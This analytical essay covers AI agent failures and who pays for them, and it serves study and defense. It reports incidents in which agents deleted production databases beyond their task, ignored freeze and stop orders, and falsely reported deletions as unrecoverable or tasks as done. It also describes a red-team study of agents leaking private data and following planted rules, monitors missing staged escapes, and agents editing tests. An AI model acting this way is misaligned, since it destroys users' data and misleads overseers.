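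The agency's report is strong evidence that account checks and refusals don't keep agents away from determined criminals. But those barriers may still stop people who act on impulse or don't know where to find another model, and those people wouldn't appear in a count of attacks.

Refusals can also hinder the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face was responding to the July break-in, its staff first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A refusal delays an honest defender during an emergency but doesn't affect an attacker who already uses an open model. AI companies could reduce this problem by approving trusted security teams in advance, but a small company may not have approval when it needs it.

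But the National Cyber Security Centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This supports Desai and Riedl's claim that AI agents mostly make a familiar problem larger. The model's training and the AI company's records did not stop these attackers, though, so protection depends on the organizations they target.

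How well that works depends on how many organizations have good security. Imagine 1,000 attacks, with 20% aimed at organizations that have poor security and always fall victim. The rest are aimed at well-protected organizations, where 1% of attacks succeed. The attackers win

1,000 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 208 times.

If cheap agents raise the number of attacks to 10,000 and nothing else changes, 2,080 attacks succeed. If the share of poorly protected targets also falls to 2%, about 298 succeed. Better security could therefore offset most of a tenfold increase in attacks, but only if a great many organizations improved at once. The agency could be right that good practice would prevent the attacks, and thousands could still succeed because many organizations don't follow it.

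The same is true of the gatekeepers in the bomb-threat example. A phone service that screens calls carefully may stop an agent whatever model it runs on, but a criminal will look for one that doesn't screen carefully, and an agent can make that search easier.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could fairly easily measure how well shops recognize agents by sending 1,000 unlabeled agents and 1,000 human volunteers to the same shops with the same shopping lists, then counting how many of each the shops stopped. Even a low rate of wrongly blocking people matters, because most visitors are people. Suppose agents make 500 of a shop's 10,000 visits, and its software catches 90% of them but also blocks 2% of human visitors. It would stop 450 agents and 190 people, so about 30% of the visitors it blocked would be people. A shop might accept that for very large orders, such as a thousand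 pizzas, but not for every sale.

Break-ins are harder to measure, because incident reports record failures but not how many tasks passed without one. AI companies would need to publish how many tasks their agents performed with production safeguards on, how often the agents tried to cross a boundary, and how often they succeeded. The first two figures would show whether the hundredfold reduction holds outside the laboratory, and the third would show how well the gatekeepers work. To show with 95% confidence that agents break in on fewer than one task in a million, a company would need about three million tasks without a break-in.

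A clean record also means little if the company's monitors miss things, as OpenAI's apparently did for more than a week. Companies could test their monitors by staging harmless escapes without telling the people on watch. If the monitors caught 40 of 50 staged escapes and had detected eight real ones, the company could estimate that about ten real escapes had occurred. That estimate would be too low if real escapes were harder to detect than staged ones.

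We don't know what criminals do after an AI company stops them from misusing its models. If the company closes the accounts of 1,000 criminals and 900 of those people carry on just as effectively with an open model, the closures have stopped only 100. Investigators could record which model each attacker used, how the attacker got access to it, and whether the victim had basic protections. If attacks multiplied everywhere but break-ins stayed rare at well-protected organizations, Desai and Riedl would be right that ordinary defenses can cope. If break-ins rose at those organizations too, better security practice would no longer be enough.

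## Whether permitted actions can still do harm

An agent can also do damage without getting around any control. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, but the agent's request had valid credentials, so Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, carried it out.

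### A valid token and a wrong guess

The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for tests. When some credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an API token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

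The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. The harm was therefore mostly a few days of work and disruption.

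When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations can be unreliable, but this one fits the facts. Railway's system received a valid account, operation and volume number. It could not detect that the agent was mistaken about which volume the number belonged to.

The agent also had written rules. The one it quoted back to Crane prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) The deletion was not a git command, so software that enforced the rule word for word would have allowed it. A sensible employee would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a live database.

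Crane says that every Railway token could do everything and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the company didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but one limited to the project might not have if staging and production belonged to the same project.

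This case is awkward for Desai and Riedl's argument that companies refuse bad requests because carrying them out is expensive. Railway had good reason to protect its customers' data, and it already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to the API within days, so the incentive worked, but only after a customer had lost its database.

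### Instructions that nothing enforces

Nine months earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database even though Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur trying out the product, had ordered a freeze on all code and actions. The agent still had access to the database, and it wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion. He recovered the data himself, and The Stack points out that Replit's beginner's guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The false report could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

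Replit responded by automatically separating the database programmers experiment on from the live one, and it started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Both changes take a permission away from the agent, whereas the freeze had apparently depended on the agent obeying it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her main inbox after it had sorted a test inbox well for weeks. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" but "don't action until I tell you to", and it began deleting emails anyway. She told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to its host computer and shut down the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware. TechBriefly (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete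 them.

The likely cause is context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a long session reaches that limit, the surrounding software replaces older text with a summary. Yue said this process lost her instruction to wait. The main inbox was much larger than the test inbox, which would explain why the problem did not appear during weeks of good results on the test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

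Yue's instruction was clear, and she knows far more about AI than most users. It failed because it was part of the conversation, and compaction, which summarizes the conversation, could leave it out. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not delete it, compaction could not have changed those permissions. The agent could still have done its job, because she had asked only for suggestions.

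### Harm built from harmless steps

In each of the three incidents, a single action did the damage. An agent can also cause harm through several actions that would each be fine alone. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, four running the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer with unrestricted command-line access and could use email and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

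One agent managed the mailbox of an invented man named Danny. The researchers had planted his Social Security number and bank account number in an email about returning shoes. The agent refused when a tester asked for the Social Security number. But when a tester claimed to be working on an urgent project and asked for a list of recent emails, then for their contents, the agent handed over everything, including both numbers.

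The agent needed permission to read Danny's mail in order to manage it, and permission to answer questions in order to work with his colleagues. The leak came from using one permission after the other, so a system that checks each step separately would approve both steps. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly. An agent with 10 tools can use three different ones in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 orders, and nobody is likely to review them all. A monitor that records what the agent has read could block messages to outsiders after the agent opens private mail, but that would also stop many replies Danny wants it to send.

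Amounts that are harmless individually can add up to harm in the same way. Another researcher sent an agent's email account about ten messages, each with an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes, until the mail server stopped working. A limit of 20 megabytes per message would have let all of them through, and only a limit on the total would have helped.

Sometimes the agent did more than the job required. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset its entire email setup and did so after she approved twice. Ash's owner could no longer use the account on that machine and had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported success, but the secret email was still in the mailbox on the mail company's website.

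In another case, Ash's willingness to accommodate a complaint made things worse. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and called every remedy Ash offered inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory, then agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people, until its owner told it to stay. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. If so, the value alignment that Desai and Riedl count as a barrier to rogue actions was part of the cause.

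### Did malicious users start every case?

In a footnote about this study, Desai and Riedl write that malicious users initiated the behavior in all the case studies where OpenClaw acted maliciously. They treat Yue's emails separately, as a mistake.

That description fits most of the eleven cases, but not all. In one, the agent's owner asked about a news story on the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and the company hosting the model cut the answer off with an "unknown error". In another, the researcher who pressed Ash to leave the server was manipulating it, but the manipulation began with a real privacy violation that Ash had committed unprompted. In a third, a tester did set out to trap Ash in an endless loop, but asked it only to keep checking a file. Ash set up two programs that would run forever and reported that the job was done.

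The study's design also limits what the footnote can prove. Shapira and her colleagues asked people to break the agents, so attackers were bound to start most of the cases. The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong and did not try to estimate how often it does, so the study can't show how many failures start by accident in ordinary use.

The word "users" is also misleading, because most of the testers were colleagues or collaborators who didn't own the agent they were testing, and the owner was often the one who suffered. A court can hold a malicious user responsible for directing an agent. But Danny did nothing wrong, and he would have lost his bank details because his agent answered messages from other people, as any useful assistant must.

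Several of the cases were authentication failures, which better engineering could prevent. For instance, one tester changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the trick in the channel where they had been talking, but in a new private channel it accepted the false name and deleted its own memory files on request. Checking the account's permanent ID number would have exposed him. The agents also had no restrictions on their tools, so the study is weak evidence about agents with carefully chosen permissions.

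### Planted instructions

In another attack in the study, a tester suggested that he and Ash write a constitution for the Discord server that Ash managed. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the tester could still edit the document. He later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to get it to shut down. He also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. Ash also shared the constitution with other agents without being asked.

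Ash had permission to read web pages, send email and manage the server's members. It used those permissions for an outsider's purposes because it had accepted his document as a source of rules. When another tester tried more obvious attacks, hiding orders in coded text, a picture and fake system commands, the agent refused every time, including more than 14 variations on the fake commands. Training seems to help most against attacks that are easy to recognize.

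Standard tests mostly measure resistance to obvious attacks. None of the 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried on an undefended GPT-5.5 succeeded. Even if those attacks were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The result is also little evidence of how the agent would respond to an outsider who first wins its trust.

A user's risk depends on how many attacks the agent encounters as well as how often they succeed. Suppose an agent reads 100 documents a day and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction (an invented figure, since nobody has published a reliable one). It would encounter 3.65 attacks a year. In the same tests, attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 1.5% of the time, which would mean one successful attack about every 18 years. The rate for the older GPT-4.1 was 36.1%, which would mean one about every nine months.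 The danger may be small for someone who uses an up-to-date model and isn't a particular target. A company that receives many targeted attacks should be much more worried, even with the same agent.

### When the harmful act is the job

The Cursor agent did not need to delete anything to finish its work, but other agents do harm with the power that their job requires. In June 2025, Anthropic reported on an experiment in which its model Claude ran a small shop that sold food and drinks from a fridge. As Desai and Riedl recount, customers persuaded Claude to sell items at a loss and to stock tungsten cubes. It also turned down an offer at a markup of 567%, the equivalent of buying something for $15 and selling it for $100.

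A shop manager has to be able to set prices and order stock, so taking those permissions away would have ended the experiment. A ban on sales below cost would have prevented the losses on individual items, but it would also have stopped the agent from selling yesterday's sandwiches at half price. And software that can only block actions could not have made the agent take a good deal, such as the $100 it failed to accept.

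A business owner who has money to spare and watches the software closely can sometimes treat these mistakes as an ordinary cost of business. Desai and Riedl mention a founder who used AI tools to set up an online store and answer its customers. When the software quoted the wrong price, he honored it, and he kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

Cheating on a coding task would raise a similar problem. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent might change the tests instead. It needs permission to edit files whether it fixes the program or cheats. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of such tasks and another on 50% (both figures are invented). A company that gave each model 1,000 tasks and the same permissions would get about 10 dishonest results from the first and 500 from the second. None of these results would look like a security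 breach. The company would have good reason to choose the first model, however carefully it had set the permissions.

### What would have prevented the damage

Some of these failures had simple remedies, and others had none that would leave the agent useful:

| Case | Narrower permissions | Approval that software enforces | A delay or a way to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it if someone noticed that the volume was live | Would have avoided days of disruption |
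| Replit | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Existed, but the agent denied it |
| Yue's inbox | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have limited the loss |
| Danny's emails | Only by blocking many useful replies | Only if the owner read every message in full | No help once someone else had the numbers |
| Anthropic's shop | A price floor would have stopped some losses | Only if the reviewer knew the right price | Little help after a sale |

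The three deletions were preventable because the agent had more power than its task needed. Write *P* for the set of actions an agent may take, *N* for those its task requires and *H* for those that would do harm. Narrowing the agent's permissions from *P* to *N* removes every harmful action outside *N*. It leaves the harmful actions in

*H* ∩ *N*,

which are both harmful and of a kind the task requires. The PocketOS deletion was outside *N*, because fixing a credential in staging doesn't require deleting live data. Selling at a discount was inside it. If Yue had told her agent to go ahead and delete old newsletters, deleting emails would have moved inside *N* as well, and no permission to delete emails could have protected a receipt that looked like a newsletter.

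Approval is better suited to those cases, but it takes the user's time. At five seconds each, Yue could have checked 200 proposed deletions in about 17 minutes. That is reasonable once, for an inbox she cares about, but someone who had to do it every morning would soon approve the whole list unread. Crane wants cloud companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. That seems clearly worth the trouble for deleting a production database, which happens rarely and can ruin a business.

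Delays work even when nobody has predicted the mistake. Railway's 48-hour window helps whether the agent acted on a false belief, followed a planted instruction or forgot an order. It also causes little inconvenience, because few people need the storage space back immediately. But a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and most actions that involve other people, such as sending email, can't wait two days.

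The evidence therefore supports using permission systems to prevent deletions, which account for the most dramatic incidents so far. The case is much weaker for leaks and bad bargains, because the software would have to know what the user wanted. Desai and Riedl's claim that many failures are familiar has stronger support. Programmers deleted databases by accident long before AI agents existed, and they have traditionally guarded against this with backups, separate test systems and access tokens with limited permissions. Replit's customers and PocketOS suffered because those protections were missing, too weak or hard to find.

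### The data that would settle it

Incident reports can't show how common harmful permitted actions are, because they overrepresent dramatic losses and leave out the tasks that went well. Anthropic's study of tool calls doesn't show this either, because it estimated how many calls were irreversible but not how many were unwanted.

Railway could now help measure how often agents make unwanted deletions, because a deletion that a customer cancels within 48 hours was probably unwanted. If customers cancelled 3% of deletions requested by agents and 1% of those requested by people, agents would appear to make about three times as many unwanted deletions per request. Railway would first have to distinguish agents' requests from people's. Its API didn't do this in April, when it treated the agent's request like one from any other program. Email and file storage companies could make the same comparison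 using items that people restore from the trash.

For other kinds of harm, agent companies could choose tasks at random, wait a week and ask the users whether the agent had done anything they didn't want. Serious losses may be rare, so the samples would have to be large. If one task in 100,000 caused a serious loss, a million tasks would yield about 10 losses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per million. With 10 million tasks and about 100 losses, investigators could also sort the losses by cause. If 60 of the 100 involved powers the task didn't need, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%, and permission systems would deserve most of the effort. If only 10 did, companies would gain more from better models and from insurance. If losses were closer to one in 10 million tasks, Desai and Riedl could reasonably say that existing arrangements were good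 enough for most users.

Surveys would miss leaks, because a user whose agent gives away a bank account number may never find out. Companies could copy the method used by the researchers who invented Danny. They could plant made-up account numbers in the mailboxes of volunteers who use agents for real work, have testers send those agents ordinary-looking requests, and count how many of the numbers the agents give away.

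## Whether an agent's mistaken purchases can be undone, and who pays

A mistaken purchase ought to be one of the easiest agent errors to repair, because the shop can take back the goods and return the money, though it doesn't have to accept every return. Desai and Riedl point to returns and chargebacks as the remedy for mistakes that neither the shop nor the bank catches, but banks also don't have to reverse every payment a customer regrets.

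Suppose Marla tells an agent to buy one printer for under $450, and it buys two at $200 each. The agent stayed within the budget, both printers work, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Marla wants $200 back for the second printer, so she first needs to know whether she has a contract to buy it.

### When an agent's order binds the buyer

American law dealt with automated orders long before language models could place them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about the deal or reviewed its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the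 person the contract would bind.

According to the drafters' comments on the 1999 act, such a program is a tool, and its user is generally responsible for the results. The intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. On this view, Marla ordered two printers. But the drafters foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to take that into account.

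Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. If Marla herself had typed 2 instead of 1 on the shop's automated website, and the site had given her no chance to catch the error, she could cancel. She would have to tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the extra printer, and not have used it. But this right covers only errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's program, so Marla has more protection if she mistypes the order than if her agent gets it wrong.

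For the agent's error, she would have to rely on the general law of mistake. She would usually need to show that the shop had reason to know about the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Neither is likely, because plenty of customers buy two printers. The shop would be more likely to have reason to know if the agent had ordered 1,000 printers to a one-bedroom apartment.

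Some lawyers, such as Greenwood and Stern in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, ask instead what the agent had authority to do. Marla authorized one printer, so the second falls outside the agent's actual authority. But she gave the agent her account and card, and the shop couldn't see her instruction. A court could well decide that the agent had apparent authority to buy both, which would bind Marla to both purchases, as the tool theory does. The two theories could produce different results if the shop had seen the instruction, because it would then struggle to claim it believed she had authorized two.

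The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which countries can enact. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law that attribution identifies the person behind an action but doesn't determine who bears the loss.

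Article 8, which is optional, could release Marla from the order if she could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. She might meet the first condition but not the second, because the shop had no reason to suspect anything. Both conditions would probably hold for the order of 1,000 printers. Article 8, like a credit limit, protects buyers much better against absurd orders than against ordinary ones.

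Legal scholars have also drafted rules specifically for agents. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules for software that makes contracts for consumers. A companion set of contract terms for businesses was still an unapproved draft in May 2026, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026).

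### The airline that had to honor its chatbot's advice

Courts have said little about shopping agents, but they have decided cases about other software that caused someone to lose money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a chatbot's mistaken advice about a discount. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on Air Canada's site that gave the opposite rule.

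Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a company's website less than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt the difference in fares, C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

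Moffatt's case helps customers when a company's own software misleads them. It helps Marla much less against the shop, because if a chatbot is part of the business that uses it, her shopping agent is presumably part of her side. She would have a better argument against the company that supplied the agent, particularly if that company had told her the agent would ask before buying. Even so, Moffatt waited 15 months from the first application to the decision, and few people would pursue a claim for that long over a $200 printer.

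### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a contract between two programs could be void because of a mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own trading program placed most of the orders that kept the market going. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped posting new orders, and over the next six days the exchange ran short of orders.

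B2C2, a trading firm, used software that calculated its prices from other people's orders on the exchange. The software's designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price to keep it running if there were too few orders. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On April 19, the shortage of orders led the exchange's software to conclude that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market price, the ether was worth

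309 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoin.

Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had believed they were paying roughly the market price. Most of the judges disagreed. In their view, the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and that kind of mistake doesn't make a contract void.

The majority then said that even if the mistake did count, Quoine would have to show that B2C2 knew about it or, under a more flexible doctrine, that B2C2 should have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened. But its software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the judges looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept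 his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a buyer.

The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and that he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. The mistake defense therefore failed, and Quoine had broken its contract, under which filled orders were irreversible. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what B2C2 would have thought had it known the circumstances at the time of the trades. He also thought that a party could act unconscionably by insisting on keeping a windfall after discovering the mistake.

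The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents, because nobody programs a language model to buy two printers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when software that doesn't always give the same output makes the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal partly answered this by saying that knowledge gained between the programming and the contract also matters. If a shop noticed that agents kept ordering two printers by mistake and left its website unchanged to profit from them, it would be in a weaker position than B2C2.

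Quoine might have won if it had written its contract more carefully. It had published a notice that it could cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the notice wasn't part of its agreement with B2C2. An online marketplace could include a similar rule for agents in its terms, such as letting customers cancel an agent's duplicate order within a day.

### Spending limits, alerts and single-use cards

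Marla would have less need of the law if the payment had failed. Whether a payment control catches the second printer can depend on something she may never think about, namely whether the agent places one order or two:

| Control | One order for two printers ($400) | Two orders for one printer each ($200) |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending limit of $450 | Allows it | Allows both |
| Alert for any payment above $250 | Warns Marla | Stays silent |
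| Card number that works only once | Allows it | Blocks the second order |
| Software that checks for a quantity of one | Blocks it | Blocks the second order only if it keeps count |

Payment companies began building controls of this kind for agents in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce replace the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number that the companies can link to a particular agent and to the customer's limits. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent give a shop a token that works only there, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time.

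These tokens protect Marla well against theft, because someone who stole the printer shop's token could not use it to buy a television elsewhere. But the shop hasn't stolen anything, and a token worth up to $450 would pay for both printers. Catching this error requires a record of what Marla asked for, as well as how much she would spend.

### Following one signed purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, creates such a record from what it calls mandates. A mandate is a digital document with a cryptographic signature, so anyone who checks it can tell who signed it and whether somebody has changed it since. If Marla wants the agent to buy the printer while she is at work, the purchase could go like this:

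1. Marla's app turns her request into an intent mandate for one printer, with a limit of $450 and an expiry date. She signs it on her phone.
2. The agent chooses a printer, and the shop prepares a cart listing the goods and the price. By mistake, the agent has asked for two. The shop signs the cart.
3. Because Marla isn't there to approve the cart, the agent relies on her intent mandate and goes ahead.
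4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and that the customer wasn't present.
5. The bank approves the $400 payment, and the shop sends two printers.

Properly designed software should compare the cart with the intent mandate and stop at the third step. If it doesn't, the parties will at least have better evidence than they would after an ordinary card payment:

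| Party | What it can prove | What it still can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Marla | She signed for one printer | Why the agent asked for two |
| Shop | It received and filled an order for two | That Marla wanted two |
| Agent company | What the agent received and sent, if the company kept logs | That Marla ever saw the quantity |
| Bank | The payment was valid and within the limit | What Marla asked for, unless someone sends it the intent mandate |

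The records would strengthen Marla's legal position if the shop had received her intent mandate, because it would then have had reason to know that the order was a mistake. She might also be able to use another part of section 10 of the 1999 act, which applies when two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. The party that followed it can cancel an order containing an error that the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check mandates but shipped two printers anyway could therefore lose the sale.

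But a signature proves only that Marla approved a document. If the app had left the quantity out of the mandate and she hadn't noticed, the order for two would have matched what she signed. If she had been present and approved the cart without reading it, the shop would have excellent evidence that she agreed to buy both. Signed records could then make it harder for her to get her money back.

### What a card dispute covers

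Marla may next think of disputing the charge. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, but use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. According to the official commentary on this rule, a cardholder who lends her card to a family member or coworker has to pay even if that person spends more than she allowed, unless she had already told the card company that the person could no longer use it. The rules for debit cards are similar.

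An agent that Marla allowed to shop seems much closer to the coworker than to a thief. If a court treated the agent as a tool, she would be no better off, because she would then have used the card herself. So protection against unauthorized use probably doesn't cover the second printer. She might have a stronger claim if an attacker had planted instructions that made the agent buy from the attacker's shop, since she never gave the attacker authority. But the rules weren't written with that situation in mind.

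Customers can also dispute an authorized payment if, for example, the goods never arrive or the shop charges twice for one order, but neither happened here. If Marla refused the delivery, she could argue that she never accepted the goods, but the shop would reply that it had sent what her agent ordered.

Geoffrey Fowler, the *Washington Post* columnist whose agent bought the eggs, had a better case than Marla. He had asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, not buy them, and OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for approval before placing an order, so he had good reason not to expect a $31.43 purchase. But the grocery delivery service Instacart received a normal order from his account and couldn't have known that he hadn't approved it. Under article 8 of the model law, he would meet the first condition but not the second.

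A card company might still have refunded Fowler, since refunding $31.43 can cost less than investigating the claim. That would be a commercial decision, and a customer can't count on the same treatment for a $2,000 laptop. Fowler's complaint was with OpenAI, whose safeguard had failed, but a card dispute is between the customer, the bank and the seller, so the bank can't use it to charge the company that made the agent.

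Returning the printer is likely to work best for Marla. American law gives online shoppers no general right to return goods they no longer want, so she depends on the shop's policy. If she lived in the European Union, she could usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, although she might have to pay the return postage. That right helps victims of agents' errors more than any of the rules on automated contracts, because nobody has to establish whose mistake it was. It doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly, such as eggs, or hotel bookings for particular dates.

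Agents could make returns easier. Greenwood and Stern propose that websites publish their terms in a form that software can read. An agent could then check the returns policy before it buys and, if two shops charge the same price, choose the one that offers free returns.

### Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet

If the agent had paid the shop from a cryptocurrency wallet, Marla could not have used a card dispute, in which the bank can take the money back from the shop. No bank can reverse a transfer once the network confirms it, so only the shop could send the money back, and Marla would have to persuade it or sue. She could still return the printer if the shop allowed it, and she would have the same rights under contract law.

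Supporters see advantages in doing without banks. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents need to make payments far below a dollar, such as $0.001 for one answer from another model, but card processors charge minimum fees of around $0.30. Xu would replace courts with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it when set conditions are met. For example, a contract could release one agent's payment to another for a computing job after checking a cryptographic proof that the job was complete.

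That could work well for a computing job, because software can check the result. The same contract could confirm that two printers had arrived, but not that Marla had wanted only one. Its designer could hold the payment for two weeks and refund her if she returned a printer, but somebody would have to confirm that the printer was undamaged. These additions would recreate much of the card dispute system.

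Nobody will dispute a mistaken payment of a tenth of a cent, but an agent that makes a million of them has spent $1,000.

Xu also wants agents to hold their own money and put their reputations at stake if they default. But under American law an AI system can't own assets, as Hoppe notes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026), and a lower reputation score wouldn't repay Marla. The loss can also exceed the payment. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), an agent told to cut transaction costs routes a payment through an intermediary, which gets the agent's owner into trouble with regulators.

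Some cryptocurrency payments can be reversed. Quoine could reverse the 13 trades because the coins were in customers' accounts on its own exchange, where it kept the records. The reversal was almost too late for some of the coins, because B2C2's software had already placed orders on nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third as many bitcoin as the trades involved.

### How well agents buy and bargain

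How much this matters depends partly on how often agents make bad purchases. In 2025, Microsoft researchers ran experiments with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they had built. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, and responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the size of this effect may have changed.

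In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude agents buy, sell and bargain over real belongings for 69 of its employees, each of whom had a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. People whose agents ran on the stronger of two models got better prices, but those with the weaker model generally didn't notice their disadvantage.

These experiments suggest that many losses will be less obvious than an agent buying two of something instead of one, though they didn't measure how often agents make that mistake. If Marla's agent pays $200 for a printer because that was the first offer, when another shop would have sold it for $170, she has lost $30. Neither the law of mistake nor card rules will get it back, and she probably won't know she lost it.

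### Who has a reason to prevent the second printer

The shop makes money on the second printer unless Marla returns it, and the bank has no reason to refuse a valid payment. The agent company is in the best position to prevent the error because it can have the agent show Marla the cart before paying. Whether it does depends partly on how much the mistake costs the company.

Suppose the company earns a $4 commission on each printer, and a confirmation step would make 50 of every 1,000 customers give up on a purchase. It would lose $200 in commissions. If the step also prevented 10 mistaken purchases that would each cost the customer $40 in postage and wasted time, customers would save $400. The company would have a financial reason to add the step only if each mistake cost it more than

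$200 / 10 = $20.

If customers bear the whole $40, the company saves nothing by preventing the mistakes. It might still add the step to protect its reputation, but only if customers noticed the errors and blamed the agent.

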